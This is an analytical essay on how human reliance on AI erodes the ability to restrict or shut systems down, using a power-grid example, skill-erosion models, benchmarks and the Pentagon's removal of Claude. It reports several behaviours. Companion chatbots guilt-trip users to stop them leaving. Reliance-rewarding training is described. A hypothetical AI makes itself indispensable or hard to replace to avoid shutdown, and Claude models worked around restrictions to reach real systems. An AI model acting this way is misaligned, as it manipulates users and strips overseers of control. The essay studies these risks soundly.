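The more reliable the AI is, the fewer people keep the ability to do without it. If people who keep that ability have 30% fewer offspring and the AI fails in 15% of generations, selection favours half the population keeping it. If the AI fails in only 3% of generations, that share falls to a tenth.

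To connect this to control, Lo and Zhao assume that humans can punish badly behaved AI systems by restricting their replication, and that the penalty is proportional to the share of people who are independent. In their worked example, good behaviour reduces an AI system's replication by 20%, and a fully independent population could impose a penalty of 50%. An AI system therefore replicates more by behaving well only if more than 40% of people are independent. With $c$ = 0.3, the independent share exceeds 40% only if the AI fails in more than 12% of human generations.

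How often that happens depends on how many generations of AI systems fit into one human generation. If each AI generation has a 1% chance of failing, one human generation must span at least 13 AI generations. If the chance is 0.2%, it must span at least 64. Faster turnover of AI systems helps people keep control here, but only because they experience more failures.

One of the two assumptions behind the result is that a failure hits everybody at once, which makes independence a kind of insurance for the lineage. If failures struck people separately, only the average would matter, and selection would favour complete reliance whenever $p$ was below $c$.

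The other assumption is that people who rely on AI leave no offspring when it fails, which guarantees that some independence survives. Suppose instead that they still had half their usual offspring. With $c$ = 0.3, selection would then preserve no independence unless failures came in more than 43% of generations. Most failures are survivable, so the model overstates how much independence would survive.

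Lo and Zhao do not fit any of this to data, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The logic could also apply to competing firms, with growth in place of offspring. For example, a power company that pays for a standby control room grows more slowly than rivals without one every year that the system works.

### Why returning is harder than adopting

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who can change their minds. Each person works either with AI, which yields a benefit $b$, or without it, which yields the person's own skill $s$, between 0 and 1. Skill grows with practice and shrinks with reliance on AI:

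$$\dot s = \lambda(1-s)\ \text{ without AI}, \qquad \dot s = -\lambda s\ \text{ with AI}$$

From time to time, people compare their results with those of someone else, and they are more likely to copy a person who is doing better. The share of people who use AI, $x$, then changes as follows:

$$\dot x = \lambda_R\,\beta\,x(1-x)\,(b-m)$$

Here $\lambda_R$ is how often people reconsider, $\beta$ is how strongly results influence them, and $m$ is the average skill of those who work without AI. AI use spreads when $b$ is greater than $m$.

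In a population of experts, $m$ is 1, so people adopt AI only if it does better than an expert. Once everyone relies on AI, anyone who gives it up starts with almost no skill. These holdouts improve as they practise, but they may go back to AI at any time. Working without AI spreads only if their average skill while holding out is greater than $b$. When people relearn at a fifth of the rate at which they reconsider, $b$ must be below 0.32 for this to happen. When they relearn twice as fast, the threshold is 0.49. If $b$ is between the threshold and 1, a population of experts stays expert and a population of AI users stays dependent.

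A temporary advantage can therefore have a permanent effect. Lambiotte simulated a period of low prices by raising $b$ from 0.6 to 1.2 and later restoring it. In the simulation, 2% of decisions were made at random so that there was always someone to copy. The population always went back to working without AI if the period lasted 15 time units, but never did if it lasted 17 or more. If people reconsider about once a week, the critical length is around four months.

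This outcome is stranger than the one in the grid example, where the system was at least an improvement at first. After the prices go back up, AI-assisted work is worth 0.6 to people who could once produce 1 without it. For people who have lost all skill, the forgone benefit is −0.4 and the fallback loss is 1, so they would still lose 0.6 by giving up AI.

A population becomes trapped more easily when people forget faster. If they forget 16 times as fast, the period of low prices needed to trap them shrinks from 37 time units to 11. The speed of forgetting does not change either threshold, because holdouts start with no ability to do without the system, however quickly they lost it.

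Who has the remaining skill also matters. Two populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. In one set of simulations, the skill of people who still worked without AI counted about three times as much as the skill of AI users, whose ability was still declining. An employer that tracked only its workforce's average skill could miss the danger.

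Lambiotte doesn't calibrate the model to data. The result depends on people copying what works now without considering what they could achieve after relearning. A power company's board can look further ahead and decide for everyone at once, so it could accept a few bad years to restore its control room operators' skills. The trap is more plausible for large numbers of freelancers or small firms that each choose for themselves.

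### When relearning itself takes skill

Park and colleagues make a different assumption about learning. Their model follows human capability $H$ and the share of work that people delegate to AI, $D$, both between 0 and 1:

$$\dot H = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

$$\dot D = \gamma(K-H)(1-D)D + \delta D^2(1-D)$$

In the first equation, people learn from the work they still do and forget in proportion to what they delegate. In the second, delegation grows when the AI's capability $K$ exceeds human capability, and also because people follow each other. The constant $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01, lets people learn a little even when they have no skill.

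In Park and colleagues' model, the factor $(H+\varepsilon)$ makes learning slow for people who know little, whereas in Lambiotte's model complete beginners learn fastest. If the learning rates $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are equal, people who have lost all their skill take more than six times as long to get back to half of full skill in Park and colleagues' model as in Lambiotte's, even if they delegate nothing in the meantime.

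Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with these dynamics and varied the AI's capability, $K$. Average human capability stayed above 0.8 as long as $K$ was below 0.8, but fell to 0.59 at a $K$ of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. In this "enrichment paradox", a small improvement in the AI leads to a collapse in what people can do without it. Their measure of AI capability divides AI scores on four professional tests by expert scores. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025, so if the threshold is real, AI crossed it some time ago.

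They also tested a rule that people must do 20% of their tasks without AI. With $K$ at 0.9, this raised capability from 0.159 to 0.305. That is 92% more, as they report, but still less than a third of full capability. In the simulation, people had to do 40% of their tasks without AI to keep more than half.

The many fitted curves in the paper by Park and colleagues rest on little data. They estimate a forgetting rate for each of four fields, each from one observed decline, and a curve with one adjustable number can always be made to pass through one point. They acknowledge this. For colonoscopy they use the Polish study, which gives a rate of 0.02 a week, whereas the Norwegian trial would give a rate near zero.

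In their larger test, they fit the first equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close ($R^2$ = 0.946 for 102 data points), but internet use isn't delegation to AI, and they accept that the data can't establish a cause.

No direct evidence supports the threshold, which Park and colleagues call a hypothesis, though they say that evidence does support their forgetting rates. Without random variation, the two equations make the independent state unstable only when $K$ reaches 1. The figure of 0.85 comes from the simulation, where chance events push people into dependence at a lower $K$.

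Another doubtful claim in the paper is that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The first equation does give about 350 years to get from nothing to half of full capability, using the learning rate of 0.013 a year fitted to the school scores. But children learn school mathematics from almost nothing in about ten years. A rate fitted to slow changes in national averages can't be the rate at which people relearn a skill when they have teachers and textbooks. Recovery could still be very slow where the last people who knew the work have gone and nobody wrote it down.

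The most important unknown for the grid is how fast a new or returning control-room team could learn to run it. That speed determines whether a suspension would cause problems for a few months or for a decade, and none of the three models measures it.

### Changing supplier and doing without

Catalini and colleagues give a reason to expect less dependence. Companies often stay with a payroll or accounting system they dislike because leaving means a lot of work moving records, reconnecting other software and checking that nothing has gone wrong. These tasks have clear measures of success, so AI agents should be able to do them, and could run the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of switching to fall towards zero where that cost is only this kind of labour.

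They expect some obstacles to remain. A supplier may hold data that a customer can't take along, business partners may refuse to move, and in regulated fields a mistake during the change could be too harmful to risk. A power grid has at least the last of these problems. The argument is a prediction based on the nature of the work, without measurements of actual switches. But it seems broadly right, and easier switching would weaken the supplier's bargaining position in the grid example. If a rival offered a system worth 108 that could take over within days, the current supplier could raise its fee in year three by just under 2, compared with just under 40 if the only alternative were the decayed control room.

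Whether cheap switching also makes safety limits easier to enforce depends on how much the specifiers need to suspend. A fault might be in one supplier's product, or in an underlying AI model that several suppliers use. Or the specifiers might conclude that no available AI system is safe enough to run the grid. The table adds two invented alternatives to the control room:

| What the specifiers suspend in year three | Best remaining alternative | Enforcement cost |
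|---|---|---|
| One supplier's system | A rival system, worth 108 | 2 |
| Every system that uses the same underlying AI model | A weaker system that uses another model, worth 100 | 10 |
| All AI control of the grid | The control room, worth 70 | 40 |

If a company can easily switch suppliers, the first limit is easy to enforce. Switching helps with the second only if some suppliers use a different underlying model, and increasing returns may have driven those suppliers out. It doesn't help with the third. AI agents that make switching easy can therefore free a company from one seller, and often from one system, but leave it just as dependent on AI.

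AI systems may often share faults. Catalini and colleagues warn that systems with the same architecture have the same blind spots, so one may approve another's mistakes. An agent that tests a replacement system could miss the fault that made the switch necessary.

Easy switching between AI suppliers could even speed up the loss of the human fallback. A board that can replace its supplier within a week has one less reason to pay for a staffed control room, because it no longer needs one to cope with losing that supplier, which is the failure it worries about most. It might reasonably let the staff go, and would then have no alternative to AI if a fault turned up in every system on the market.

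## What brings the dependence about: adoption, training and the system's own aims

Dependence can result from an ordinary business decision in which the AI system has no part, as when a power company lets its control-room staff go because AI suppliers are easy to replace. It can also grow because a developer profits from it, because training happens to reward it, or because it serves the system's own aims. In the grid example, suspension costs 40 in year three whatever the cause. But the cause determines what could have prevented the loss, and how much we must assume about the system to explain the dependence.

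| How dependence arises | Who gains from it | What it requires of the system |
|---|---|---|
| People adopt something useful | Possibly nobody | It does the work well |
| A developer designs for retention | The developer | It follows the design |
| Training rewards reliance | Possibly nobody | Its behaviour adapts to a score that reliance raises |
| The system makes itself indispensable | The system, by its own aims | It has long-term aims, can tell who might restrict it, and can affect their alternatives |

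### Adoption without any aim

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever seeks power. They say economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work. Payments for labour have made up around 60% of American GDP for more than a century. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content, and it would have much less reason to do so if its taxes came from AI companies instead.

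Competition drives the change, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight will be slower than rivals that hand decisions to AI, and may lose its business to them. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop building a skill because they expect AI to take over the work. A school-leaver who thinks AI will soon run every control room will train for something else. The power company's fallback could therefore start to weaken before the company deploys any AI.

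Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to spread to others. For example, voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on influencing the law. The researchers conclude that it isn't enough to make each AI system do what its designers intend.

An essay on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts much of this but disputes the conclusion. If AI ends wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. A few of them might end up with nearly everything, but that would concentrate power among humans. The essay argues that the heads of governments and AI companies would lose power as well only if their AI systems were misaligned, meaning that the systems failed to serve the interests of the people they work for. Otherwise these few people could ask a truthful AI adviser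 where things were heading and agree to stop.

One reply is that people can lose control of something they still formally own. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends them. Similarly, an AI system may faithfully serve an institution without serving any of the people nominally in charge of that institution. The dispute depends partly on what "aligned" means. A system that does whatever its developer approves of could take part in the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, but one that understood and protected people's long-term interests would presumably warn them about it.

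The objection is weaker on the narrower question of safety limits. The power company's board keeps its property and legal authority and gets honest advice, but in year three it still leaves a faulty system running.

The essay also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. That is a good reason not to settle every detail now, but in the grid example, the cost of enforcing a limit rises from 10 to 40 while the board waits to learn more. Early warning helps only if somebody acts on it while the control room still exists.

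Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the theory leaves out politics. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects movements and countermovements, and thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could provoke major conflict. This is a fair criticism of gradual disempowerment as a forecast. In the grid example, a trade union that won a rule requiring staffed control rooms would stop the decay. But the union would find it harder to get the system suspended in year three, because its own members would be among those left without electricity.

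Ordinary use can also lead to emotional attachment. Kim, in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, reports that among 234 university students in Singapore, habitual use of AI predicted deeper attachment over time. Kim also interprets a survey of 301 American adults as showing that people use AI before they feel close to it, but a one-time survey can't establish that order. Kim uses "reactivation resistance" to mean the ability to keep a system off after shutting it down. The protests after OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model suggest that attachment could weaken this ability.

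### Designing for retention

Many companies earn more when people use their product for longer. This is especially clear with AI companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner and make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. They checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something interesting to come, or ignoring the goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It focuses on wellbeing and belongs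 to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit.

In one test of these tactics, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a neutral farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When the companion begged them not to leave, people stayed for 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained why people stayed.

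These results show that a chatbot can delay someone's departure by a minute or so, which is far from showing that the person depends on it. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would give up the app, so the tactics may not serve the company well. The audit can't show whether developers asked for this behaviour or it emerged from training, but the result for Flourish suggests that a developer can avoid it.

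A supplier of grid software could make it hard for a customer to leave by storing operating records in a format that no rival can read, or by offering to take over staff training and then letting the training lapse. The system itself need not do anything to encourage the dependence.

### How training can reward reliance

Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's reactions. Raters or users say which replies they prefer, a second model called a preference model learns to predict those judgments, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its replies get higher predicted scores. If reliance raises the score, training will favour whatever produces it, even if nobody wants users to become reliant.

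*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) is an early statement of this problem. Its example is a recommendation system whose developers judge it by how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The system can improve its score by learning what users like, as the developers intend, or by changing the users, for instance by making their tastes more predictable. The paper calls such a change *auto-induced distributional shift* because the system's own behaviour alters the people or data it then encounters. An incentive to cause this shift is *hidden* as long as the system behaves as if the incentive weren't there, but a change in the training method can reveal it.

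An invented example shows how this could work for reliance. An assistant can help people with a spreadsheet either by showing them how to do it or by doing it for them. Let $a$ be the average rating for a visit and $r$ the chance that the person comes back for another. The total rating the assistant can expect from one person is then

$$V = a + ra + r^2a + \dots = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

| | Rating per visit, $a$ | Chance of return, $r$ | Total, $V$ |
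|---|---|---|---|
| Showing them how | 0.85 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Doing it for them | 0.80 | 0.9 | 8.0 |

People slightly prefer being shown how to do a task to having it done for them, so training that scores each visit separately favours showing them. Training that scores the total across visits strongly favours doing the task for them, because people who haven't learned the skill keep returning.

Scoring each visit separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because the incentive to make users dependent can return when the developer chooses between versions of the assistant. If the developer trains several versions this way and releases the one with the most users after a month, the version that teaches least may win.

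The same thing could happen with the grid. Suppose a supplier scores its systems by how long customers keep them running, and one customer in five discovers a serious fault in the fourth year. Customers whose control-room staff are still in practice suspend the system when they find the fault, while those whose staff are out of practice leave it on. A version that lets staff fall out of practice is therefore kept running by all its customers that year, compared with four in five for a version that keeps them practised. The first version would score higher, and the supplier could not tell from the score that some customers had kept it running despite a serious fault.

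Reliance could also raise scores more directly if people prefer replies that leave them less independent. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something close to this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used AI classifiers to find conversations with "disempowerment potential", which are those that could distort someone's beliefs or in which the person leaves moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

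In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users had often asked for what they got, such as a complete script for a message to a partner. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted on the AI's words against their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. Training on ratings given before users feel that regret would encourage responses that disempower them.

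Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model favours disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts meant to draw out such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and had a standard preference model pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. If the preference model favoured disempowerment, the share of disempowering replies among its picks should have risen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed in either direction. This is weaker evidence for the worry than the user ratings are, although a preference model that neither favours nor penalises the behaviour won't remove it either.

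Disempowerment in this sense is also different from dependence. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars because they have GPS are not disempowered, although they have lost a fallback. They treat reliance as a separate factor that can make disempowerment more likely. Among 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance, about a quarter came from users whose other sources of support had collapsed. A transcript can't show whether the AI contributed to that collapse or people turned to the AI because of it.

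### Testing how chatbots behave

Several benchmarks test whether chatbots tend to make people more reliant, but they define this differently. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models and found "user retention" in 77% of the relevant replies, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. It counted a reply as user retention if the reply tried to build a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is, so the figures don't show how often models discouraged people from leaving. The prompts were also designed to provoke such replies, and all the models are now old.

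*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the loss of a skill. In 500 of its 3,000 tests, a simulated user asks for guidance on a problem and asks not to be told the answer. The average score across 25 models was 33.5%, and the best model scored 62%. A typical reply explained the method at length and then gave the answer. This didn't make the replies more useful, since the simulated users had asked not to be told.

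Another 500 tests check whether a model refuses a close personal or professional relationship, such as being someone's partner or financial adviser. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored between 89% and 94%, but the later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people may reasonably disagree about which relationships a chatbot should refuse. But the earlier scores show that developers can train a model to refuse them, and the drop shows that developers can lose this behaviour while improving the model in other ways.

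More recent models still do poorly on learning. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns with simulated users. On learning and skill development, the models showed the desired behaviour, such as guiding a student's reasoning, in 45.9% of the relevant conversations. They avoided the harmful behaviour, such as doing a student's analysis for them, in only 16.3%. Both figures were the lowest of the 14 areas tested. The models also encouraged dependence more often with simulated teenagers than with simulated adults.

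The simulated users in ImpactBench were persistent, and expert reviewers judged that 71% of a sample of conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Ordinary users may push less hard, so failure rates are probably lower in daily use. All three benchmarks rely on AI models to judge the replies, and none measures what real people can still do afterwards.

Developers' own rules discourage some of this behaviour. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to optimise for engagement or reliance, but accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, discourages behaviour that could add to people's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. These rules suit a chatbot and its user, but they wouldn't prevent dependence in the grid example. The board would endorse its reliance on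 the system every month, because the system does the work better than the staff did. A rule that protected safety limits would have to be based on whether the board could still restrict the system without serious disruption.

### Systems with aims of their own

A system with long-term aims would have the same reason to avoid restrictions as to avoid being switched off. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that such a system could protect itself by becoming indispensable. This has advantages over openly resisting shutdown, because the system doesn't have to lie or tamper with its off switch. It would pass a test for deception and could satisfy a proof that it always accepts shutdown, and most of what it did would look like good service.

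However, the argument needs more than a general wish to keep running. The system would have to work out that the specifiers' decision depends on the cost of enforcing a limit, and it would need some way to raise that cost. It would also have to be patient, because in the grid example suspension costs more than the 25 of harm it would avoid only after 18 months of disuse. A model that its developer replaces after six months gains nothing from raising the cost unless its aims include what happens to its successors.

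The operators' loss of skill makes the grid dependent on AI in general, but it protects a particular system only if no other can replace it. If another system could take over within days, suspending the current one would cause little disruption, however much skill the operators had lost. A system trying to secure its own position would therefore also have to make itself hard to copy or replace, perhaps by keeping poor records of how it runs the grid. An inspector could notice that more easily than the slow loss of human skill.

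None of the studies described here tested whether a model fosters dependence in order to weaken its safety limits, and none shows one doing so. The benchmarks record what models do but don't establish why. When a companion tells a user "I exist solely for you," which may sound self-protective, the words could come from a developer's instructions or from training on romantic fiction.

An experiment could test for the motive in a simulated power company. A model would run the grid for three simulated years and choose repeatedly between two ways of working that yield exactly the same, one of which gives the control-room staff regular practice while the other leaves them idle. The experimenters would vary what the model reads in the company's documents:

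- In one version, a review in year three may suspend the model, and the reviewers will weigh the cost of suspension.
- In another, the reviewers may suspend it but will ignore the cost.
- In a third, the reviewers will weigh the cost, but they can suspend only a different system at another company.

Leaving the staff idle protects the model only in the first version. If the model leaves them idle more often there than in the other two, its behaviour depends on how idle staff would affect its own limits. Simulated runs can be repeated enough times to detect fairly small effects. If the true rates were 40% in the first version and 30% in the others, about 350 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

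A positive result would not show where the tendency came from, since training that rewards continued use might produce it in a model that has no long-term aims outside such situations. A negative result would be hard to interpret if the model had recognised the simulation as a test, so the experimenters would need to check how often it did.

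## What happened when embedded AI systems were withdrawn or restricted

Only real withdrawals show how hard people find it to give up an AI system they rely on. The fullest record comes from the US Defense Department, which removed Claude from its systems in 2026.

### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, mainly to sift intelligence reports and help plan operations. Tiron reported in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* in March 2026 that Claude had until recently been the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, describes Claude in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* as more like a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software and couldn't set off a weapon.

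Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling in one of two lawsuits over the dispute, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two.

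In February, Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's case in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current AI isn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that the law hasn't caught up with AI that can combine scattered, legally purchased records into a picture of anyone's life. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation and would help the Pentagon move to another supplier if asked.

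The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not restrict what the military may lawfully do. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*, quote the Pentagon as saying it wouldn't let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". The Pentagon also argued that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the restrictions created a national security risk.

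The California court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The court noted that days before banning Claude as a risk, Hegseth had threatened to declare the model essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it. But in September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Seventeen former officials then asked that court to rehear the case, arguing that the stated security risk was a pretext (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*).

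### Seven months to remove it

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth allows six months for the handover |
| 3 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, orders removal within 180 days |
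| 2 April | Davies reissues the order and the 180 days start again |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 10 September | Under Secretary Emil Michael says that about 90% of the work has moved to other models |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the designation |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

The six months ran out on 27 August, so the news that use had ended came 39 days late. Much of the delay was administrative. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) shows that the April order moved the deadline to 29 September, which accounts for 33 of the 39 days. The Air Force then took seven weeks to issue its own version, which was less than a page long. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on the BBC's, instead attributes the delay to the number of systems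 that contained Claude. If the last use of Claude ended a week before the news came, the Pentagon met its revised deadline.

Davies would consider exceptions only for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The order could therefore be waived where there was no fallback, much as the grid company's board leaves its system on in year three. A contracts lawyer quoted in Alper's (2026) *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down* expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

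Claude also stayed in use during the war with Iran. In her March order, Davies had warned of potentially catastrophic risks to troops. Later that month, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the department would need more than a month just to start replacing its Anthropic products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

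Some of the people who had to carry out the order resisted it. Reuters reported in an article carried by Air Force Times during the phase-out that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle. Other developers were frustrated at losing the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this."

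### Estimates of the time and cost

Estimates of how long the removal would take varied widely, partly because people were describing different parts of the job. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. The rest was slower, because each connection to other software needed separate work and the new model needed security approval. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months.

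Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that recertification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. This proved too pessimistic for at least one large system, Palantir's Maven, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets. Maven contained workflows built with Claude, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of it. By 10 September, Michael had told reporters that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon had rushed the migration, so Saunders may have been right about the usual pace.

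Nobody has published a total cost. Saunders said the cost of replacement was substantial and productivity would suffer. An official told Reuters that staff were using Excel for some searches that Claude used to do. Contractors may not know which of their programs rely on Anthropic somewhere in the supply chain. Lockheed Martin expected minimal disruption because it didn't depend on any single supplier of language models.

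People also disagreed about whether the replacements were worse. A contractor complained to Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that Grok was far faster than both. Neither is neutral, since contractors had to redo their work and Michael had led the failed negotiations. Another official said that Claude at home took 20 minutes to do work that took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the government platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

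Operators learn where a particular model tends to go wrong. Kahn expected that for a while after a change, they might check for the old model's mistakes and miss the new one's. Removing a system can therefore create a less visible risk, even when the replacement is just as good.

### What the Pentagon had lost

Most of these complaints are about forgone benefit, either because Claude was better than the alternatives or because people had built useful things with it. There is little sign of fallback loss, since staff could still search data in Excel and had probably not forgotten much after about two years of using Claude. Some complaints are also about the one-off work of rebuilding software, which would have been necessary even if people had fully kept up their skills.

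The Pentagon also took the easiest kind of exit, replacing one company's AI with AI from OpenAI, Google and xAI instead of trying to do the work without AI. Its general dependence on AI may even be growing. One official told Vincent that staff aren't allowed to bring in any work they haven't run through AI at least once. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, but his remedy was to have several.

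The case is also an imperfect test of enforcing safety limits because the Pentagon removed Claude to escape such limits. It formally cited a security risk, but the California court found no sign that officials expected Anthropic to sabotage its model, and the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract after the ban. If officials had believed that Claude was about to fail in combat, they might have switched it off within days despite the disruption.

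Even a sincere board may need time to replace a faulty system, and whether it suspends the system in the meantime depends on the state of its fallback. Suppose the grid company finds its fault in year three and needs seven months to install a safe replacement. The board leaves the faulty system on because it yields 85 a month, while the decayed control room would yield only about 70. If the control room could still yield 100, the board would suspend the system at once, and the region would be better off by 15 a month, or 105 over the seven months.

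The dispute also bears on what a supplier can demand from a dependent customer. In the grid example, the power company gives in to its supplier in year three because losing the system would be worse. The Pentagon instead accepted the disruption. Hegseth said troops would never be "held hostage" by technology companies (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). But Anthropic's two limits had been there from the start, and it had offered to keep supplying Claude during a handover. A supplier that threatened to cut off service during a war would have had much more leverage, although a government, unlike a power company, can compel a supplier to provide service.

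Changing supplier also did not entirely free the Pentagon from the limits. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude. It said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It later had to amend its agreements, and Scientific American reports that it added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public.

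### GPT-4o: withdrawn, restored and retired

OpenAI met a different kind of resistance after it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from the options in ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmth, which fits the research on attachment to chatbots. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying customers, and they had it again within a week.

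OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. It announced the retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model on 13 February. The announcement said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI said it had brought the model back the first time because some subscribers needed longer to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style, and that it had since worked on the personality of its newer models.

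The 0.1% figure understates the remaining reliance on GPT-4o. Only paying customers could choose the model after August, and most people use ChatGPT for free. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. Still, almost everyone had switched to newer models during the six months when both old and new were available.

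OpenAI's aim in August 2025 was to simplify its product, not to enforce a safety limit, so it could reverse the decision without accepting any danger it had identified. A company that had withdrawn a model because it was harmful would have had a stronger reason to keep to its decision, but its customers might have been just as angry and could still have cancelled their subscriptions.

A few months earlier, OpenAI had made a safety-related change to the same model with little trouble. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it withdrew the update within days. The previous version was available and still worked well, and the new one had not been out long enough for anyone to build anything around it.

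### Anthropic restricts its own tests

Developers sometimes tighten a limit even though the burden falls on them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published that October, reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually Claude had met a restriction and worked around it. Anthropic considered the harm minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

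Tests on copies of websites can miss problems that appear only on the real internet. Anthropic accepted some loss of realism even though its models had done little damage. The case shows that a company that relies on AI can put caution ahead of convenience.

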